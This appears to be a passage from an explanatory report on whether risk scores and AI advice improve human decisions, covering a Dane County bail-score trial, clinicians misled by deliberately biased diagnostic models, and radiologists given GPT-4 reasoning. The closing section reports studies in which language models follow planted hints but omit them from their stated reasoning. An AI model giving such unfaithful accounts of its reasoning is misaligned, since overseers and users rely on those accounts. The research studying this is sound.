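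Adding the changes in the two kinds of mistake gives just under 2 fewer mistakes per 100 cases with the score. Chance could easily produce this difference, since a simple 95% interval from the same counts runs from about 9 fewer mistakes to about 6 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjust for differences between the arrestees, also find no significant improvement. The score may still have helped or harmed a little.

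### How the score changed decisions

The printout had some effect on commissioners' decisions. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in about 76% when they had, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. They would have made most of those matching decisions without the score, but a court without a comparison group would have seen only the 76% and might have thought that its commissioners were following the score closely. The share of people who had to post cash hardly changed (25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it), so the score mainly affected who had to pay.

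In the full trial, Danser and colleagues found larger shifts in bail decisions for some people. Among those with a new-crime score of 5, 58% got a signature bond when the commissioner had no printout and 45% when he had one. Most of that difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. Yet people committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

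In the first-year data, 28.7% of non-white men and 24.1% of white men had to post cash without the score. With it, the figures were 29.9% and 26.6%. These raw rates don't account for differences in risk, but when Imai and colleagues compared men of similar estimated risk, they also found no significant effect on racial differences. They found signs that the score made commissioners more lenient with women and stricter with riskier men, which widened an existing gap between the sexes. This finding is tentative because only 400 of the 1,891 people were women.

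Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the lack of effect on crime and missed court dates. First, the PSA didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail itself had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave under one bail decision and not under another. If so, even a perfect forecast could not have prevented much crime through bail.

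This second explanation also affects what we can learn from the first-year analysis. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the person would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if he would also commit one on cash bail. In the first-year data, 23% of people with cash bail committed a new crime, compared with 29% of those on signature bonds. A decision that counts as correct can therefore deprive someone of money or freedom without protecting anybody. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say that removing it would require stronger assumptions.

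### What if the score had decided alone?

The score did not decide any case in the trial, but the researchers could still put limits on how well it would have done. In 659 of the 943 cases without a printout, the commissioner's decision matched what the PSA would have recommended, so the two would have been right or wrong together. In another 195, the commissioner gave a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail. The records show how these people behaved after release, and the score would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on each one who stayed out of trouble.

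That leaves 89 people who had to post cash although the PSA favoured a signature bond. Nobody knows how they would have behaved with one, so the researchers calculate the best and worst cases for the score. In the best case, all 89 would have been safe to release, and in the worst, none would. The cases with a printout narrow this range, because commissioners in those cases gave signature bonds to some similar people.

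Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, even in the case most favourable to the score, decisions based on it alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the commissioners' decisions did. The gap was clear for non-white arrestees and for men. For non-white arrestees, decisions based on the score alone would also have led to significantly more mistakes in total, although race is not one of its inputs. The results for white people and for women were inconclusive.

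The paper's summary that algorithms did worse than the judge is a little too strong for new crimes. Over all arrestees, the data clearly favour the commissioners over the score alone only if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a crime by someone on a signature bond. If the two are equally bad, the comparison is inconclusive. The evidence for the commissioners is stronger for violent crime, where an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that they did better even if an unnecessary bail counts for only 0.35 times as much as a violent crime. The score alone did not do clearly better at any weighting they tried, from one-hundredth to a hundred.

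The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to decide. It was harsher than the commissioners in every group. Llama 3 is far weaker than today's models, so this result is mainly useful as an example of the method, which can test any system on the same cases without putting its decisions into effect.

Given these findings, it is hard to blame the disappointing result on commissioners' failure to follow the score. If they had followed every recommendation, more people would have had to post cash unnecessarily. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that commissioners reliably overrode the score when it was wrong. They calculate that the best policy would be to show the score only for people with many risk factors, but that this would cut mistakes by only about one per 100 cases.

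### Limits of the trial

The trial covered one county and one score, and the detailed first-year results are interim. The same officials also worked both with and without the printout. If a commissioner learned from the printouts to take missed court dates more seriously, he might have done so in the odd-numbered cases, which had no printout, and the comparison would then understate the score's effect. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that one case affected the next, but gradual learning is harder to rule out.

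The method also assumes that the printout could affect an arrestee's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash. But commissioners could set other conditions, such as monitoring or drug testing, and the score may have influenced those. The trial did not vary how the score was explained, so we can't learn from it whether better explanations or training would have helped.

### Overrides in other courts

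Judges elsewhere also often depart from risk scores, and they do so systematically. According to the summary of Stevenson and Doleac's research in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), after Virginia introduced risk assessment for felony sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that the same research found strict adherence to the scores led to less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending and relatively longer sentences for the young.

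Some of these overrides may not be errors. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people think it makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who discounts a 19-year-old's score may agree with the prediction and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

Other overrides are harder to defend. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The judges who did worse were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. An average over all judges can therefore hide the fact that some judges' overrides help while others' do harm. The sample is small, however, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

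*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites more favourable evidence for algorithms. In a 2018 analysis of New York City bail cases, simple machine-learning models predicted missed court dates better than judges did, while reducing both jailing and racial disparities. The analysis compared models with judges, so it doesn't show what judges would do with a model's advice.

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies too, so the score may have contributed little to this result. A trial like Dane County's can separate the score's effect from the effects of other policies. Researchers have since run another trial in Utah, which *Triage Score* (2026)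 uses to assess and improve the PSA.

### Testing the person and the system together

A deployer that justifies a system by saying it leads to better decisions needs to compare people using the system with similar people working without it, and check whether the outcomes the deployer cares about improved. An accurate score is not enough evidence, and neither is a high rate of agreement, since agreement was 70% even without the printout.

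The duty is strongest towards the people whom the score leaves worse off. For every 100 people with a new-crime score of 5, about 13 more had to post cash because the judge saw the printout. The county could not tell them that this had made anyone safer. It might defend the score on other grounds, for example that a public formula makes hearings more consistent, but it would need evidence for that too.

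Dane County randomised only the advice, and a commissioner decided every case, which weakens the objection that the trial wrongly experimented with people's liberty. Giving the score to every commissioner without knowing whether it helps would also be an experiment, and the county would learn much less from it.

Dane County deserves credit for running the trial and hearing the results in public, but it didn't wait for them before acting. In a December 2019 memo, county policy manager Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results came four years later. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says that the score "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements" and that the study found no harm either, but still describes the score as a tool that commissioners may use.

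## Clinicians given a biased diagnostic model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the output of a diagnostic model, including some deliberately bad predictions. Unlike the Dane County trial, this experiment varied the explanation that came with the advice, by giving a random half of the clinicians a picture of what the model had relied on. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians who could see that logic would catch a model that was going wrong, and found that mostly they did not.

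### The experiment

The participants worked in 13 states and took an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause. They judged each condition separately because a patient can have more than one.

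The first two vignettes came without AI and set each clinician's baseline. The next six came with a model's rating for each condition, using a standard model in three vignettes and a biased one in the other three. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

The researchers built the biased models to make systematic errors. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It actually estimated age from an X-ray, but the researchers presented it as a pneumonia model. Real models can pick up similar shortcuts by accident. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, for example, a model trained on their records may treat being a woman as a sign of lower risk.

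| | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Most of the 4.4-point gain came from the model, not the explanations, since clinicians gained 2.9 points without any explanation. The remaining 1.5 points are small compared with the width of the intervals. When the model was biased, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2. They may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they did not come close to reversing the loss.

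The Hospitalist reported that without explanations, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. For example, an 84-year-old with heart failure might get antibiotics because the model wrongly indicated pneumonia.

A hospital could easily miss this. Suppose a model gives biased predictions for one patient in ten and standard predictions for the rest, all with explanations. On the experiment's figures, average accuracy would rise by about 3 points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1), and the hospital would probably consider the model a success. But accuracy for the patients with biased predictions would fall by about 9 points, and if the bias concerned age, those patients would all be old.

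### Why the heatmap raised so little alarm

The explanations were heatmaps, which are feature attributions for images. One simple way to make a heatmap is to cover a small patch of the image, run the model again, and record how much the output changes. After doing this for every patch, the software colours the patches that mattered most and lays the colours over the original. Other methods produce a similar heatmap from the model's internal calculations.

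In one patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap highlighted the lung in yellow. In another patient, the biased model's heatmap highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, because bone density is a clue to age. The second patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought these heatmaps made the problem obvious, and had expected participants to notice it and stop relying on the model.

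The heatmap, though limited, correctly showed that the model was using the bones, but it still didn't help clinicians much. Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations may misstate what the model did therefore doesn't explain this result.

A heatmap shows where a model found something but not what it found. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap and warn that users fill it with their own expectations. A doctor who finds a sign of disease in the highlighted area will assume that the model used that sign. If she finds nothing there, she can't tell what the model used. To infer from highlighted collarbones that a model is guessing the patient's age, a clinician has to know already that models can learn such shortcuts. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that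 AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

People often recommend these models because they find patterns that doctors miss, so a clinician who saw an odd heatmap might also reasonably take the highlighted bones as a sign that the model had detected a pattern she hadn't. The experiment did not test this or any other explanation for the result.

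The participants were also hospital generalists with a median age of 34. Radiologists, who read X-rays all day, might have been more suspicious. The study was an online survey with no real patients, and clinicians might take more care on a ward, although an editorial published with the study predicted that the usual time pressure would make such errors worse.

### Automation bias among radiologists

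Biased AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. The best-known evidence is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

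| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the advice was wrong. The gap between the columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so it overstates the harm. Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

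Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to mark an abnormality. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, but it suggests a problem that heatmaps can do little about, because the software had marked nothing for them to explain.

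### When explanations helped

Explanations have done better in dermatology. Chanda and colleagues built a system that outlines the features it detects on a mole and labels them in dermatologists' vocabulary. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features from a list. The explanation therefore gives the rule behind the diagnosis, although the software that detects each feature remains opaque.

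In one study, 116 clinicians were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with the diagnosis and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. But explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the system slightly more often when it explained its diagnosis. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

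A second experiment was more favourable. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a revised system on 76 dermatologists and found that explanations raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. They suggest the result was better because the system was more accurate, it displayed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence in every case.

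The gain was statistically significant but modest. Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so 2.8 points is about one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. They diagnosed the same images first without explanations and then with them, and nobody took a second look without explanations for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

The revised system also produces the diagnosis and the list of features as separate outputs, so the features it names no longer have to be the ones that led to the diagnosis. The less faithful explanation came with the better result. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that faithfulness doesn't matter, but they are a reminder that an explanation can help a doctor by directing her to something she can check herself, whether or not it describes how the model works.

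Reviews of the wider evidence suggest something similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions such as heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effects on decisions were less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar past cases or named medical concepts seemed better for both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call the research methodologically fragile, so this ranking could easily change.

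The results may be mixed partly because an explanation can both protect people from wrong advice and make them more likely to accept it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with advice from an AI system, and some of them saw which features had driven each recommendation. People who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links from trust and responsibility to behaviour are correlations. The pattern is still worrying for medicine, where clinicians are accountable for the diagnosis however responsible they feel.

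### People and AI together

Whether explanations help is part of a larger question about whether people and AI work well together at all. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Outperforming the better of the two is a demanding test. A hospital that will not let software diagnose patients by itself mainly wants to know whether its doctors do better with the software than without it.

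By that standard, AI support has now had some clear successes. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method, in which two people read each image. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work and without more false alarms. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that the AI-supported readers were not missing dangerous ones. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that flagged growths in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous one from 40.4% to 54.8%.

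The results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. Fifty doctors worked through written cases with GPT-4, an early language model, or with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are far stronger, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the doctors failed to benefit from a model that already outscored them.

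Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how easily a doctor can check the advice. A doctor can inspect a flagged spot in a few seconds, but checking a complete diagnosis requires much of the reasoning needed to reach it. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits the other results well. A dermatologist can look for the grey pattern that the software has outlined, but a clinician can't use a heatmap over the collarbones to check a diagnosis of pneumonia.

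*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast outside medicine. Adding explanations to the AI's answer did not help people on visual puzzles but helped considerably on verbal logic problems, where they could follow the argument.

### Remedies and their costs

If clinicians can't spot bad predictions, the software could hide them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine states, again using cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For some of them, the message "the model defers to you" replaced any prediction that a filter had marked as potentially harmful. The table covers only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

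| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions ended the extra overtreatment, but clinicians still missed 11 more needed treatments in every 100 than they did without AI. The researchers think clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a hint that the patient didn't have it, even though everyone in that group had ticked a box acknowledging that it didn't mean this. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may well be worse than giving an unnecessary one.

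Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed to avoid most of this problem. But they were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with the tools may not be the reason. The filter was also unrealistically good, because it used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to hide and so caught every wrong prediction. A hospital wouldn't know the true diagnoses in advance, so its filter would let some wrong predictions through.

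Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. The hotel-review experiment that Buijsman cites worked this way, and participants kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles. They got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer, though the researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 49%, but they were more confident. The surer people were of their first answer, the less likely they were to switch.

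Committing to an answer therefore seems to make people resist advice, which helps when the advice is bad but wastes good advice. Neither experiment directly compared people who decided first with people who saw the advice straight away, and neither involved clinicians, so the size of the effect in a hospital is hard to estimate. The loss of time is more certain, because a radiologist who must finish her own reading before seeing the software's gives up some of the saved work that made the Swedish result attractive.

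Training and warnings have not solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians whose advice from a language model contained deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those whose advice did not contain the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

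Buijsman cites an experiment in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. The participants were laypeople doing online tasks, but the small difference suggests that written warnings, such as Wisconsin's cautions about COMPAS, may do little to make readers discount a score.

### Accuracy or explainability

These experiments bear on the argument over whether medicine needs explainable AI. London argues for putting accuracy first in areas where doctors don't understand the underlying disease, and the harms he considers include needless tests as well as missed diagnoses. The philosophers Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a system that has proved reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at the dose. They want medical expertise to support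 the kind of inference the system makes, in addition to accuracy on a test set. A pneumonia model that relied on bone density would presumably fail this requirement.

Buijsman replies that patients depend on the accuracy of the final decision, and that a more accurate model can make that decision worse. In a study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85% accurate system made worse choices than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. He also questions whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explainability, since several studies have found no clear trade-off between them.

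The experiments on clinicians support Buijsman's point about outcomes, but give much less support to explanations as the solution. Jabbour's participants needed to recognise a bad model, and the heatmaps hardly helped them. Buijsman accepts that current explanations typically fail to produce appropriate reliance, which is partly why he would rather change the AI's role than insist on explaining its outputs.

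A modified version of London's argument also holds, in which "accuracy" means the accuracy of doctors working with the system, as measured in a trial. On that definition, the Swedish result is a good reason to use AI in breast screening, and it would be odd to withhold it because it was hard to explain. But the trial has to measure the right things for long enough. Sánchez reports that experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. But if the doctors did lose some skill, they also became less able to oversee the software.

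Explanations may be more useful to other people than to the clinician making the diagnosis. An engineer who saw many heatmaps highlight the bones could reasonably suspect that the model was estimating age, and would have time to investigate. This fits Buijsman's second argument for explainability, that people who want to correct a system after complaints need to know what went wrong with it. Jabbour likewise recommends that researchers look for biased behaviour before a hospital starts using a model.

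That search doesn't always require an explanation. Krishnan's argument about patterns of outcomes implies that a hospital would have found the bias without heatmaps if it had compared its error rates for patients over and under 80. The patient with the wrong diagnosis can't make that comparison, and her doctor, who sees one patient at a time, probably can't either. Because the hospital can, there is a reason to hold it responsible for checking rather than rely on each clinician to notice.

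## Radiologists given a language model's reasoning

A language model can give its reasons in sentences rather than as a heatmap. It might write that a scan shows a blocked artery and that the patient has just had surgery, and a radiologist can check those claims against the scan and the notes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether such reasoning improves diagnoses. Radiologists who received it did better than those given any other form of advice, but part of the advantage probably came from better answers rather than from the reasoning.

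### The experiment

The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. In an online survey in late 2025, each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is normally multiple-choice, but here the radiologists wrote their own diagnoses.

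Twenty-four of the radiologists, chosen at random, worked without AI. The others saw advice that the language model GPT-4 had generated from the same text and images. One group got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a third got one diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning behind it. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

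| Advice | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | 95% interval | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 | −1.8 to +11.8 | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | −4.0 to +9.0 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | +5.3 to +19.2 | 30% |

"Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first one on its list. Some radiologists may have reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation accompanying the wrong diagnosis was correct.

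The group given step-by-step reasoning also beat the group given only a diagnosis, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Yet radiologists rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose among them by asking its doctors would have missed the difference.

### Where the gain came from

Radiologists followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses 91–94% of the time when they saw its reasoning and 81–90% of the time when they saw only a diagnosis, but they followed its wrong diagnoses about equally often in both cases. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped them identify and correct GPT-4's errors, which is true in comparison with the ranked list but not with the diagnosis alone. The figures for wrong diagnoses rest on very few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the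 20 when it reasoned step by step.

The ranked list did surprisingly badly. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second, but radiologists still mostly followed the first. The researchers suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. That might explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that weren't on the list, but it doesn't explain why they passed over the correct diagnosis when it was listed second.

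The step-by-step group also received better advice, with one more correct diagnosis in 20 than the group given only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time. When a diagnosis given alone was wrong, about 28% followed it, so between none and 72% found the right one. The extra correct diagnosis would therefore account for roughly 1 to 4.5 points of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage in accuracy.

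The researchers tried to separate the two effects and got mixed results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists given the reasoning still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis as those given only a diagnosis. The researchers also compared the groups on just the cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all three were wrong. On those, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with only a diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison uses fewer and easier cases, so it could have missed a real benefit. Even so, the list, which was the worst kind of advice overall, did as well as the reasoning once both were equally accurate.

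The length of the advice may also matter. The reasoning averaged 189 words and the bare diagnosis 63. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the gain over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6. This adjustment may go too far, because reasoning might help partly by making doctors spend longer on a case.

A cleaner experiment would have GPT-4 reason step by step for everyone but hide the reasoning from half of the doctors, so that both groups saw the same diagnoses from the model. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to this in a study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. They asked 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five patients each from admission records. The doctors gave one diagnosis unaided, a second after seeing ten suggestions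 from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions improved the scores of doctors who were less experienced or came from other specialties, but the reasoning added no significant improvement.

When the right diagnosis was missing from the ten suggestions, doctors usually failed to improve and sometimes did worse, and adding the model's reasoning did not fix this. The study counts doctors who stayed wrong together with those the list misled, so its results don't show how much harm the bad lists did. It isn't surprising that the reasoning didn't help, since arguments for ten wrong diagnoses give a doctor little reason to consider another one.

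### When the model is usually right

Spitzer's experiment used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which newer models have long since surpassed. Even so, the model did better alone than any of the groups of radiologists, which changes what we should want from an explanation.

Suppose a newer model is right in 95 of 100 cases, and radiologists treat its advice as the step-by-step group treated GPT-4's. That group followed about 92% of correct diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones, so the radiologists would reject seven or eight correct diagnoses and three or four wrong ones. Even if they found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong one, they would be right in only about 91 cases, fewer than the model alone. Overriding the model helps only if the doctor is more likely than the model to be right in the cases where they disagree.

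*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. All of them got advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, and in about two-thirds of those cases it had been right. The most successful group was right 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better by always following the AI.

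Half of the participants also saw written explanations, which raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Participants with explanations followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those without. But they rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations therefore improved decisions without noticeably helping participants tell good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement.

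This result comes from car buyers rather than radiologists, and GPT-5.1's explanations were short arguments for its verdict, but the result suggests another way average accuracy can mislead a hospital. If a model is nearly always right, any text that persuades doctors to agree with it will raise their average accuracy, even if the text also makes them accept the model's rare mistakes. A hospital that wants doctors to catch those mistakes has to measure separately how often they do. If the model is right 95% of the time, 20 typical cases would contain about one error, so researchers would need far more cases or would have to add errors on purpose.

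Doctors may still be right to override a very accurate model, for example if a patient mentions an operation that isn't in the record, or if the model's reasoning describes a fracture that the radiologist can see isn't there. Step-by-step reasoning is more useful than a bare diagnosis for deciding when to override the model, because it gives doctors more claims to check.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

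All of these experiments measured whether explanations help people. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes this from whether an explanation seems sensible and whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an explanation that is sensible but not faithful. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on memorised patterns for adding numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which is correct but isn't what the model did.

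Language models often generate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer. This reasoning can influence the answer, but so can other things. Barez and colleagues consider the reasoning faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and the steps include everything important that influenced the answer. They also ask for sound logic, but they accept that a model can faithfully report a bad argument.

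The usual test plants an influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A.
3. If the model now answers A, the hint probably caused the change.
4. Check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it.

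If a hint changes the model's answer on 40 of 100 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the model scores 25%. Barez and colleagues report that in the best-known version of the test, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 25% and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When the models didn't acknowledge the hint, they typically argued for the hinted answer as if they had worked it out from the question.

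Results from 2026 vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with freely downloadable weights and found scores from 39.7% to 89.9%. Redwood Research tested 30 models, including more recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. It found that Anthropic's newer models still used such hints, though less often than older models did. Anthropic had written that its newer models hardly used them any more, which would make the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them.

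It is hard to tell from these numbers whether models are becoming more faithful. Many of the newest ones show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions. The scores also depend on which model judges the reasoning. When Redwood had two versions of Claude judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts, the newer one rated them much more faithful than the older one did.

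Models fail in similar ways on medical questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, each with a line stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did in 51% of cases.

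Afolabi and colleagues also deleted from each question, one at a time, the details that the model had cited in its reasoning. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the cited details weren't the model's real reasons. If a patient has five signs of appendicitis, a good doctor would still diagnose it if one were missing, even though all five could be real reasons for the diagnosis.

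In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any short account of a huge calculation has to leave things out. When they gave models more room to reason, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. Their objection is fair for models in general, but it helps less when the omitted factor decided the answer, because someone who wants to know why a model chose A needs to hear about the professor.

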